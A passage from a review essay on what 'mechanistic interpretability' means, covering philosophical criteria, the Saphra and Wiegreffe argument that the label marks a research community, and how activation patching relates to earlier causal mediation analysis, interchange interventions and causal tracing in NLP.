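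Some neuroscientists have begun to doubt the mechanistic approach in their own field. In *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (The Transmitter, 2026), Bence Ölveczky of Harvard recalls that he could trace signals step by step through the retina and the brain areas that zebra finches use to sing. When he turned to the cortex, he had to reconsider what counts as understanding.

### Four criteria, tested on cases

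Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the most explicit definition. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, not the system around it, which may choose among the predicted tokens, use tools or combine several models. An explanation based on the induction circuit is model-level, but one that explains an AI agent's behaviour from its written reasoning is not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this boundary is a historical accident. New mechanists wouldn't set the boundary in advance, because they count whatever is relevant to a phenomenon as part of its mechanism. If an agent fails because its model misuses a search engine, the search engine may belong in the explanation.

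An explanation is "ontic" if it refers to things that really exist, and not to fictions that help people make predictions. Explanations that refer to attention heads meet this criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a failure is a 2023 study by Varma and colleagues, which relied on a hypothetical measure of how efficient a circuit is. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define ontic explanations as consisting of "real, physical entities", but also describe neural networks as inherently abstract and not physical. Read literally, the criterion would exclude every explanation of a network. They presumably mean that the explanation should describe structure that is really in the model. Even then, it is hard to judge whether the features that a sparse autoencoder finds are really there, because the method assumes that features are linear and rarely active.

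For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a causal-mechanistic explanation must go step by step from cause to effect. This rules out explanations that offer only a correlation, a general law or a purpose. A part-of-speech probe reports only a correlation, and "this head is there to copy names" states only a purpose, so neither qualifies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow no unexplained gaps, which makes this criterion about as demanding as the strictest causal definition. Machamer and colleagues share this ideal of completeness but accept that scientists often work with partial descriptions.

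Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't discuss falsifiability separately, but the account of the curve detectors is falsifiable, because the handmade weights might not have worked. The label "related to language" is hard to falsify, since almost any text that activates the feature would fit it.

### Is there one correct way to take a network apart?

Williams and colleagues agree that the field is looking for what philosophers call mechanistic explanations, but they think the field could learn from the philosophical literature. One lesson is that behavioural experiments can help find mechanisms, though researchers often contrast them with mechanistic experiments. A scientist has to know what a system does before looking for the mechanism, and a carefully designed behavioural test can reveal odd errors that only certain algorithms would make.

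Williams and colleagues also question the search for a single correct set of features. Rabiza describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The researchers could get a coarser or finer picture of the layer by changing the number of features. Many people consider this a defect because they assume that a network has one true set of features. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to biology, where scientists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without having to decide which level is the real one. They would judge each way of dividing a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network's behaviour.

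This is persuasive for descriptions at different levels, but it doesn't resolve disagreements at the same level. For example, the two algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tested on their XOR networks are competing accounts of the same steps. New mechanists want to know how a mechanism actually works, not just how it might work, so a useful explanation can still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are closer to this view, since they assume each network contains an ideal explanation for researchers to recover. But they too accept that the best explanation for a person depends on the precision that person needs.

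Philosophy can also help with the word "feature", which Olah had found hard to define. Researchers sometimes use it for something in the model, such as a direction in its activations, and sometimes for something in the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. With separate words, researchers can ask what a model represents without also deciding whether single neurons or combinations of neurons represent it.

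### Which work would gain or lose the name?

If researchers adopted the philosophical sense, whether a study counted as mechanistic interpretability would depend on what it explains, not who carried it out. Williams and colleagues already use the term this way and apply it to earlier work in NLP, computer vision and explainable AI. An older NLP study would count if it located a function in particular neurons and showed how they contributed to the output. Behavioural experiments could also count as part of a wider search for a mechanism. Research on agents and their tools could count too, unless the model-level criterion also applied.

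Other work, such as probing, would not count as mechanistic in the philosophers' sense, at least on its own. A catalogue of sparse autoencoder features only lists parts until someone shows what they do. A study of how concepts are arranged geometrically inside a model describes an arrangement, not a process, yet a paper on that subject won first prize at the 2024 ICML workshop. An ablation that harms a model's performance would not be enough either, because it identifies a part but not what the part does.

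Research on induction heads would still count as mechanistic in the philosophical sense, because new mechanists accept incomplete accounts and let each field decide where an explanation can stop. The strictest causal definition excludes this research, so the philosophical sense fits mechanistic interpretability's best-known work better. But it would be harder to apply to individual papers. If Kästner and Crook are right that the term describes a coordinated research strategy, the same probe could be mechanistic in one project and not in another, and a reader would need to know about the whole project to tell.

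## Does the phrase name a method or a community?

If "mechanistic" refers to causes or mechanisms, a reader should be able to judge from a study alone whether it is mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that by 2024 this often didn't work, because people also used the phrase for the output of a particular group, whatever its methods. Their argument has four steps:

1. In computer vision, the label marked a real difference, because most interpretability research there meant saliency maps.
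2. The people who used it then moved to language models, where NLP researchers were already pursuing similar aims with similar methods.
3. The newcomers stood out mainly for their backgrounds, their concern about AI risk and the places where they published, so the label came to identify authors (the narrow cultural sense).
4. NLP researchers later adopted the label because students, funders and attention had followed it, and it came to cover everyone (the broad cultural sense).

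The history of Olah's dispute with saliency maps supports the starting point well. The rest of the argument depends on what happened after 2021.

### Similar methods in language research

The NLP interpretability community was already well established when Elhage and colleagues published their work on transformers. The BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020, the ACL's main conference gave interpretability its own track.

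Saphra and Wiegreffe match the methods of the NLP and MI communities. NLP researchers had represented words as lists of numbers and added and subtracted them to solve analogies, and MI researchers later added similar lists to a model's activations to steer its behaviour. NLP researchers had looked for single neurons that track sentiment or syntax, often checking their findings with interventions, and MI researchers looked for circuits. Both groups also argued over the same questions, such as whether a correlation is enough and how complicated a probe can be before its results mean little.

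From this, Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the goals and methods of MI research on language models directly continued those of the existing field. That is a little too strong, since they acknowledge that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies. But a new result like this wouldn't normally require a new name for the field, and NLP researchers who welcomed it could have kept calling the subject interpretability.

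### Who the newcomers were

Many of the newcomers hoped that understanding advanced AI would make it less dangerous. In November 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, a summary of discussions among researchers who used the name. It lists Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind as taking part, along with some independent researchers. All five are AI companies or safety organisations, and none is a university.

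Training programmes brought in more people by the same route. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider MATS, which began in 2021, a key point of entry for people with no background in machine learning. According to Wikipedia's article *Mechanistic interpretability*, a fifth of the programme's projects in summer 2023 were on the subject. Nanda supervised many of the participants, and recalled in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* that he had mentored nine of them at once. Other programmes followed, and a reader commenting on Nanda's 2025 guide for beginners, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, recommends PIBBSS, Pivotal and LASR Labs.

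The newcomers relied on forums partly by choice. Some members of the alignment community opposed publishing the work more widely because they feared it would help companies build more dangerous systems. In 2024, Bereska and Gavves observed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the most accessible introductions were still scattered across blogs and lists. Popular tutorials usually began their history of research on language models in 2021 or 2022, so their readers could easily have assumed that there was no earlier work.

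That assumption still affects how people describe the field. In 2025 Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers five years earlier to hundreds. BlackboxNLP was already in its third year in 2020, so the handful can't include everyone then studying the internals of language models. It makes sense as a count of the people around Olah, which fits the narrow cultural sense of the term, but it could also be a count of people reverse engineering circuits, because in 2020 the two groups were largely the same. This overlap makes it hard to find evidence that separates the method from the community.

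### What Nanda counted as mechanistic in 2022

Nanda, an influential member of the MI community, had to say what belonged in the field when he wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a popular guide from 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he avoided a strict technical definition and wrote instead that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

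But near the beginning of the guide, Nanda defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering neural networks "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms", much as Elhage and colleagues had the year before. Nanda discussed culture much later, when comparing the field with the rest of interpretability research, and warned readers there that he was biased.

Even there, he began with technical differences. He wrote that research on saliency maps mostly treats a model as a black box, while MI researchers examine its internals. He had more trouble distinguishing MI from "white-box" research, which also studies weights and activations, and suggested that MI was arguably a part of it. He wrote that MI researchers more often study one model on one task in great detail, but admitted this was far from universal. After these comparisons, he wrote that the field "mostly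 feels distinct to me". His reasons included the kinds of evidence people care about, which is a matter of scientific standards as much as culture.

Nanda's lists of techniques are more revealing than his definitions, because he had to put each technique under one heading or the other:

| Technique | What researchers do | Nanda's heading | Do they alter the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Replace an activation with one from another input | MI | Yes |
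| Logit lens | Read a prediction from a middle layer | MI | No, though skipping the later layers has the same effect |
| Maximum activating examples | Collect the inputs that make a neuron fire most | MI | No |
| Feature visualisation | Adjust an image until a neuron fires strongly | MI | No |
| Probing | Train a classifier on activations | Non-MI | No |
| Integrated gradients | Use gradients to estimate the importance of an activation | Non-MI | No |
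| ROME | Edit weights to change a fact the model gives | Non-MI | Yes |

No technical definition produces this division. Under the narrow technical sense, collecting the inputs that make a neuron fire shouldn't count, because it only shows a correlation. Nanda himself called this evidence weak. Under the broad technical sense, probing should count. The list makes more sense as an inventory of the tools that people in the circuits tradition used. Olah's team had relied on feature visualisation, for example, while probing was a staple of NLP research. Nanda introduced the other techniques as "less central" and said they were not his main area of expertise.

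Saphra and Wiegreffe consider a different example from these lists inconsistent. Nanda put activation patching under mechanistic interpretability and credited it to the ROME paper, a 2022 study of how GPT models store facts, but he put ROME itself under the other heading. However, his entry for ROME describes only the paper's editing technique. Editing a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome changes its behaviour without necessarily explaining it, whereas patching helps identify which components matter. It is therefore reasonable to call patching mechanistic interpretability and editing an application.

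The example counts slightly against the idea that Nanda was sorting by community. One of the paper's four authors was Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP. If Nanda had sorted by the authors' connections, he would presumably have treated both of the paper's techniques the same way.

### The return of gradients

Saphra and Wiegreffe also argue that the MI community gave up the distinction that Olah had coined the phrase to make. By 2024, its members were again using gradients to work out what mattered to a model's output. Saphra and Wiegreffe's examples include attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023 as activation patching "at industrial scale".

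Ordinary patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow in a model with thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates the result instead. If a is a component's activation on the normal input, a′ is its activation on the other input, and M is the measure of performance, then

importance ≈ (a − a′) · ∂M/∂a

The gradient ∂M/∂a is the rate at which performance changes as the activation changes. Suppose again that M is the model's score for "B" minus its score for "C" on the string "ABABA". If replacing a head's output would lower one number in that output by 0.5, and M falls by 6 for each unit that this number falls, the estimated importance is 0.5 × 6 = 3. One run on each input and one gradient calculation give estimates for every component, although they can be inaccurate when the effect of a change is far from linear.

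This gradient-based method is less like a saliency map than it sounds, because it approximates an intervention on part of the model. The New England workshop later welcomed feature attribution in general, which is much better evidence that the old boundary had gone.

Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, put the cultural interpretation most bluntly. He posted in 2024 that he still didn't fully understand the difference between mechanistic and non-mechanistic interpretability, but that it seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network?" This is one person's tentative impression, but an expert who works on closely related problems should be able to recognise a clear technical boundary if there is one.

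### Why NLP researchers took up the name

In 2023 some NLP researchers complained publicly that MI papers ignored earlier work on language models. Many nevertheless began to call their own research mechanistic interpretability. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they had practical reasons for using the label and wanted to signal that they were taking part in the MI community's discussions.

One reason was student interest. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people about to start doctorates which area excited them most, and reported that the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability, though he wasn't sure how this had happened. At several elite universities, student societies held discussions of AI risk and interpretability over free meals.

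Money was another factor. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for MI research. Many people in the movement consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. According to Wikipedia, Olah wrote the interpretability part of a 2021 request for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders. Olah, who had coined the phrase, thus helped decide what a major funder would ask for.

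Workshop acceptances suggest that attention moved quickly. BlackboxNLP 2023 received 66 submissions and accepted 46, including 17 extended abstracts (Belinkov, Hao et al., 2023). The following summer, the first ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability accepted about twice as many papers. The comparison is rough, because the two workshops had different rules and BlackboxNLP also presented 19 papers from the main conference's supplementary volume. Still, a researcher choosing how to describe a new paper in 2024 would have seen that mechanistic interpretability had the larger audience.

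The evidence that people changed their vocabulary for these reasons is weaker. Saphra and Wiegreffe show that students were keen and that grants existed, but they don't identify any researcher who adopted the phrase to attract either. NLP researchers may instead have found the circuits work useful, started using its methods, and adopted the name too. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention several NLP studies inspired by circuits. One could compare the two explanations by following individual research groups over time. If a group's methods stayed the same when its label changed, incentives would be the more likely cause.

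Nanda posted in 2024 that many people who used the term didn't seem to identify with effective altruism at all. He said he was happy to see the field grow beyond that bubble.

### How far the argument holds up

The main problem is how Saphra and Wiegreffe assign research to the two communities. They count a paper as MI work if its lead authors entered the field through the MI community or the associated alignment community, and as NLP work if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL's interpretability researchers. Because they sorted papers by their authors' backgrounds, they were almost bound to find that background distinguished the groups. Their finding does not establish that other people use the phrase in the same way.

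Saphra and Wiegreffe note that not all authors in the MI community call their own work mechanistic interpretability, since some define the term more strictly. This is a problem for the narrow cultural sense, because those authors evidently think the phrase describes something about the research. It is also somewhat unclear who belongs to the community. In the slides for their November 2024 talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe attributed the spread of the term to researchers "self-identifying" as doing mechanistic interpretability, and they asked the audience to raise their hands for each community. A computational linguist who had recently adopted the label would have been an MI researcher by self-identification but an NLP researcher by the paper's standard.

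A fair test of the argument would compare studies that use similar methods but carry different labels. Saphra and Wiegreffe offer one good pair, probes and sparse autoencoders, which they regard as two versions of the same approach because both read interpretable features from a model's activations. A probe looks for a feature the researcher has chosen, while a sparse autoencoder finds features without a target chosen in advance. Neither provides causal evidence on its own. Yet Nanda listed probing as a non-MI technique in 2022, and sparse autoencoders became one of the MI community's central interests in 2023.

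One technical reason to treat sparse autoencoders and probes differently is that a sparse autoencoder tries to find the network's own variables, which Olah considered the central task, whereas a probe only tests for something the researcher already had in mind. But this reason became less convincing as MI researchers returned to probes. In his 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda, who was then running a mechanistic interpretability team, called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. Probes had not become any more causal since 2022. Either they now counted as mechanistic interpretability because the community used them, or its members had come to accept the broad technical sense of the term. This example can't show which explanation is right.

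Much of the other evidence consists of social media posts. These are a reasonable source for what the phrase suggests to people, since posting is one way people use it, but a poor source for how common each use is. Researchers are more likely to post if they feel that a rival group has ignored them. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't count how often authors use the phrase in each sense, though such a count would be feasible. Readers could classify the aims of all the papers that use a method such as activation patching, without seeing the authors' names. If the authors' networks predicted whether a paper used the phrase much better than its aims did, Andreas's suspicion would be right.

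Saphra and Wiegreffe also write as members of one of the communities they compare. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, whose editors included Belinkov, one of the researchers whose complaints they quote. They thank Olah and Nanda for discussing the paper with them, although this doesn't mean that either agreed with it. They credit the MI community with making interpretability popular and give an unflattering account of why NLP researchers adopted the name, so the paper is not simply a defense of their own side.

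The argument shows that the term has a cultural sense and that technical definitions alone could not predict how people applied it. It leaves open whether the cultural sense was the usual one, and its account of people's motives is the least certain part.

### Defending a technical meaning

Few people have denied that usage is inconsistent. Olah wrote in 2024 that the phrase had become "an umbrella term for a variety of other things" since he coined it. Williams and colleagues mention in a footnote that it sometimes refers to a specific community, such as the people associated with the two Circuits threads. Sharkey and colleagues also acknowledge the inconsistency, and both groups choose a technical definition for their own work.

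Choosing a definition is sensible in a paper, because authors can decide what they mean by a term. It is less effective as a reply to Saphra and Wiegreffe, who describe what other people mean by it. The definition that Sharkey and colleagues chose, based on how networks generalise, also doesn't separate the MI community's work from most NLP interpretability research, which likewise tries to find out how a model handles a whole class of inputs. By that definition, NLP researchers had been doing mechanistic interpretability since about 2016, and Saphra and Wiegreffe would accept this.

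Bereska and Gavves offer a distinction that would exclude more work. In their review, they set the field apart by its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely and its motivation to make AI safe. The ambition is a real difference, since NLP researchers more often asked whether a model had learned some particular aspect of language. The motivation makes the definition partly cultural, because it depends on the researcher's reasons. Two people could run the same experiment, one to prevent a catastrophe and the other to learn about grammar, and only the first would be doing mechanistic interpretability.

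Nanda (2024) defined the field by a hypothesis in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk he gave that July. He said that models learn algorithms people could understand, but nothing in training encourages legibility, so researchers have to reverse engineer the algorithms without fooling themselves. A hypothesis makes a better boundary than a feeling of distinctness because people can accept or reject it whether or not they belong to the community. It would also give the phrase a precise use, because the phrase would then cover only research that depends on there being an understandable algorithm to find. That would exclude a probe that detects lies, which doesn't depend on one.

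Lee Sharkey argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field is held together by a paradigm, which is more substantial than social ties. He took the term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it for the shared assumptions and exemplary achievements that guide scientists' choice of problems. In his account, mechanistic interpretability has gone through two waves within its paradigm. He thought the second had recently reached a crisis and a third might be about to start. He warned that his argument was vague and partly subjective.

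If he is right, MI researchers share ideas as well as acquaintances. But in Kuhn's account, scientists acquire a paradigm mostly by working through the same examples during their training, so a paradigm and a community tend to develop together. People who learned the subject from the same guide, under the same few mentors, would probably use similar methods and know many of the same people. To that extent, the phrase can name both a method and a community. Saphra and Wiegreffe's case is strongest for the years around 2022 to 2024, when another community used many of the same methods but usually wasn't included under the name.

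They also describe remaining differences in subject matter. NLP researchers more often use linguistics and automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, to analyse models. MI researchers have been more interested in circuits and in how abilities emerge during training. These are differences of emphasis, since both groups have published on most of these topics.

### Has the divide narrowed?

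In 2023 the organisers of BlackboxNLP tried to bring the two groups together. Belinkov posted an open invitation to MI researchers. He pointed out that NLP conferences had interpretability tracks and argued that shared conferences would help everyone, even those who disagreed about methods. The organisers also invited MI researchers to a panel discussion on mechanistic interpretability, held at that year's workshop in Singapore.

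When the panel discussed the divide, MI researchers were submitting more papers to general machine learning conferences, but Nanda conceded that this effort had not extended to specialised NLP venues. One obstacle was the ACL's policy on preprints, the versions of papers that authors post online before review. The policy discouraged researchers who were used to sharing results immediately, and the association changed it in 2024. Some of the separation therefore came from this policy and doesn't prove a lack of interest. But according to the slides from November 2024, after the change, MI researchers still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP "despite outreach".

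Movement in the other direction was easier to see. David Bau, another author of the ROME paper, gave the first talk at the 2024 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, according to the programme by Barez and colleagues. Mor Geva, one of the workshop's organisers, had published on the inner workings of transformers at a leading NLP conference two years earlier. Belinkov co-wrote a paper for the workshop. He also worked on circuits made of sparse autoencoder features with Bau and Eric Michaud, an organiser of the first New England workshop. Saphra and Wiegreffe later took roles in workshops that had "mechanistic interpretability" in their names.

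In September 2025 Sharkey and colleagues published their review in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal that would have been an unusual outlet for the MI community a few years before. The team includes people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations, as well as from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. One member is Atticus Geiger, who had published early work on causal interventions at BlackboxNLP in 2020. These examples show that prominent members of both groups now work together, but they are weak evidence about the hundreds of less prominent researchers. To learn whether they do too, one would need to compare whom they cite and write with.

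The arguments have changed too. Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the work on causal abstraction, wrote a comic rap about a feud between advocates of sparse autoencoders and advocates of causal methods. In his notes to the lyrics, *Methodological disaster zone*, he places both sides in one "interp community". The song is slight evidence, but the feud it describes is about methods and has little to do with how people entered the field.

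Interpretability researchers have disagreed about other words, such as "feature" and "explanation", and they usually sort out such disagreements by arguing at the same conferences. But NLP researchers adopted "mechanistic" before the two groups had argued much at shared conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe worry that the common label makes the field look more united than it is, while people in each group continue to repeat the other's work.

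They also considered what might happen if the alignment community lost faith in mechanistic interpretability, as some of its members already had. Many researchers might leave and some of the funding might disappear, but they expected others to carry on. Nanda has since explained, in a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and now measured its progress on practical tasks related to safety. It was still called the mechanistic interpretability team, although it had given up the aim by which Nanda had defined the field in 2022.

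## Is it a new name for older causal analysis?

Some NLP researchers accuse the MI community of rebranding. This can mean that MI researchers gave an old operation a new name, failed to cite earlier work, or found nothing new. Each accusation needs its own evidence, and one can be right where the others are wrong. The ROME paper, for example, gives a new name to an old operation, but it also cites the operation's source and reports a new finding.

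The accusation that MI renamed older methods is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare two experiments step by step. The MI community popularized the name "activation patching", but NLP researchers had already published the same kind of experiment in 2020, using even older ideas from statistics.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. A trial that compares patients with and without the drug measures the drug's total effect, which combines its direct effect with its effect through the aspirin. Causal mediation analysis separates the two. Aspirin is the mediator, a variable on a path between the cause and the outcome.

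The direct effect is what the drug would do if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect is what would happen if patients did not take the drug but took as much aspirin as it would have led them to take. James Robins and Sander Greenland wrote about these effects in 1992, and in 2001 Judea Pearl gave the definitions that NLP researchers later used.

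A drug trial cannot observe the same patient both taking the drug and not taking it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that neural networks don't have this problem, because researchers can run a network on the same sentence repeatedly and change whatever they want each time. The team treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a language model's input and its output, and studied gender bias as a test case.

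One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". They measured bias as y, the probability that the next word is "he" divided by the probability that it is "she". In their worked example, these probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to about 13.1. They then defined three effects:

total effect = y("man") / y("nurse") − 1

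direct effect = y("man", with the component as it was for "nurse") / y("nurse") − 1

indirect effect = y("nurse", with the component as it was for "man") / y("nurse") − 1

The total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. If replacing a single neuron's activation raised y from 0.14 to 0.28, that neuron's indirect effect would be 1.

To measure an indirect effect, Vig and colleagues inserted an activation from a run on "The man said that" into a run on "The nurse said that", which is activation patching. The earlier experiment with "ABABA" and "ACACA" follows the same steps. It reports a difference between two runs, while Vig and colleagues mainly reported a proportion. They also tried differences and got similar results.

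Their main experiment on neurons combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was about 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommended the same kind of comparison five years later. Replacing about 4% of the neurons together had as large an effect as replacing all of them. The neurons also depended heavily on one another. Their separate effects added up to only 4, so testing them one at a time would have missed nearly all of the bias.

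For attention heads, the team used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model might continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and transferred the heads' attention weights, which determine how much each head draws on each word. Ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small were enough to match the effect of all 144, and the first six selected were all in layers 4 and 5. The total effect on these sentences was small, however, at about 0.25.

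### Testing an algorithm inside BERT

In a second study from April 2020, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts also used swaps, but to find out whether BERT followed a particular algorithm.

The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, children who are holding flowers are holding plants, because "plants" is the more general word. Adding "not" reverses the inference, so children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers. A simple algorithm can solve every case by determining which word is more general, storing the result, and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

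After some extra training, BERT answered 90% of the negated examples correctly, up from 2%. The researchers then looked for the stored result at three token positions in each of 12 layers, or 36 places in all. Probes could read it accurately in 34 of them, which barely narrowed down the places BERT used. So the researchers used interchange interventions, a term this paper introduced, to replace all the activations at one position and layer with those from another example. If that place held the stored result, the answer should flip when the two examples had different results and stay the same otherwise.

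After trying swaps in all 36 places, the team chose the most promising one and made about 7 million swaps there, covering every pair among 2,678 examples. BERT did not behave like the algorithm on the whole set, but a search found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which the swaps had the predicted results. If the swaps had affected the answers at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below one in 100 million. This is good evidence that BERT had learned something like the algorithm. The word "partially" in the title is accurate, though, because even the largest group contains less than 4% of the examples.

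Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component, while this study tested a prediction about what the component stores. Geiger and colleagues explicitly aimed for an explanation at Marr's algorithmic level, which Olah's team also hoped to reach. They admitted that their method had no formal grounding yet, and some of them later developed the theory of causal abstraction to provide it.

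### "Agreement mechanisms" before the 2021 definition

In June 2021, six months before Elhage and colleagues defined mechanistic interpretability, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues published *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, which applied the method of Vig and colleagues to grammar. Its stated aim was to explain the mechanisms by which language models make verbs agree with their subjects.

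The researchers gave models the beginnings of sentences, such as "The athlete", and compared the probabilities of "confuses" and "confuse". Then they made the subject plural, saved each neuron's new activation, and inserted it into the run with the singular subject. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, some with the verb directly after its subject and others with adverbs, a phrase or a clause in between.

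In GPT-2, the layers containing the most influential neurons depended on whether anything came between the subject and the verb. When nothing did, the neurons' effects grew steadily towards the later layers. When even one adverb did, the effects peaked at the start and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero by the end. Another language model, Transformer-XL, behaved similarly, but a third, XLNet, had much the same pattern for every sentence structure. GPT-2 with random weights showed almost no effect after the first layer.

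Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms. "Mechanisms" is a generous word here, since the two different curves show that the influential neurons are in different places but not what steps they carry out, which the new mechanists would want to know. The team also tested attention heads and found nothing consistent. The paper shows that NLP researchers were already looking for mechanisms with causal methods, although it explains much less than the account of induction heads does.

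Researchers have continued this line of work using its own vocabulary. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) divides research on syntactic mechanisms into probing and causal analysis, and classifies the 2021 study as causal analysis.

### From mediation to causal tracing

The ROME paper is where many MI researchers first met the operation. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find where a model recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They used three runs:

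1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but the experimenter resets the activations at one token and one layer to their clean values.

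The indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15 for the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the blocks that process each position separately. Restoring their output alone recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention.

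Meng and colleagues called the procedure causal tracing, but they openly identified it as causal mediation analysis and cited Pearl as well as Vig and colleagues. Belinkov, who had worked on the gender bias and agreement studies, was one of the four authors.

Nanda's 2022 guide attributed activation patching to the ROME paper, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the two 2020 studies with first applying the technique to neural networks. Two later papers that Nanda co-wrote corrected this. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) cited Vig and colleagues for the technique and described it as a variant of causal mediation analysis. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) listed interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it.

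### One operation with different settings

The names do correspond to some differences in how researchers first used the operation:

| Name | Early use on neural networks | What researchers replace | Where the new value comes from | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | Vig and colleagues, 2020 | A neuron's activation or a head's attention weights | The same sentence with one word changed | Proportional change in the ratio of two probabilities |
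| Interchange intervention | Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | All activations at one token and layer | Another example from the task | Whether the answer matches an algorithm's prediction |
| Causal tracing | Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Activations at one token and layer, in a run damaged by noise | The same prompt without noise | Recovery in the probability of the right answer |
| Activation patching | MI community, by 2022 | Any activation, such as a head's output | Usually another prompt | Any measure of performance |

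The direction of the replacement matters most. The earlier system copies its input into two variables, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0, putting the clean value of A into the corrupted run changes the output to 1, so A is sufficient for that output. Putting the corrupted value of A into the clean run leaves the output at 1, because B is still 1, so A is not necessary. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, causal tracing is the first kind of test, for sufficiency, and resample ablation is the second, for necessity. An experimenter who ran only one of them could misunderstand what A does.

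The source of the new value matters too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* warns that replacing a value with noise or zeros can push a model into states it would never reach on ordinary text, which makes the results harder to trust. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resample ablation as probably the most principled option, because it takes the value from another real input. The 2020 studies were better designed than causal tracing in this respect, since both used real sentences, but Meng and colleagues reported that their causal tracing results held up under different kinds of noise.

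An experimenter makes these choices within one method, and the names don't reliably show which choice was made. In *How to Think About Activation Patching*, Nanda preferred "activation patching" for both directions and "causal tracing" only for putting clean values into a corrupted run, but apologised for not following this consistently. A reader of his guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer*, commented that its definitions of these terms no longer matched those in his later post. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues found that some authors also used "activation patching" for removing a component, and others for arbitrary changes to an activation.

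The accusation of renaming is correct for activation patching, and MI researchers have in effect accepted it. But others also renamed existing methods. "Interchange intervention" first appeared in a BlackboxNLP paper, and Belinkov co-wrote the paper that introduced "causal tracing".

By 2026 the older name was back in ordinary use alongside the newer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats activation patching, causal tracing and interchange interventions as synonyms and calls the technique a practical application of causal mediation analysis, crediting Vig and colleagues. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, also introduces patching as mediation analysis.

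### Who complained, and about what?

Saphra and Wiegreffe collected several of the best-known complaints from social media. Each is about something different, and none is about activation patching.

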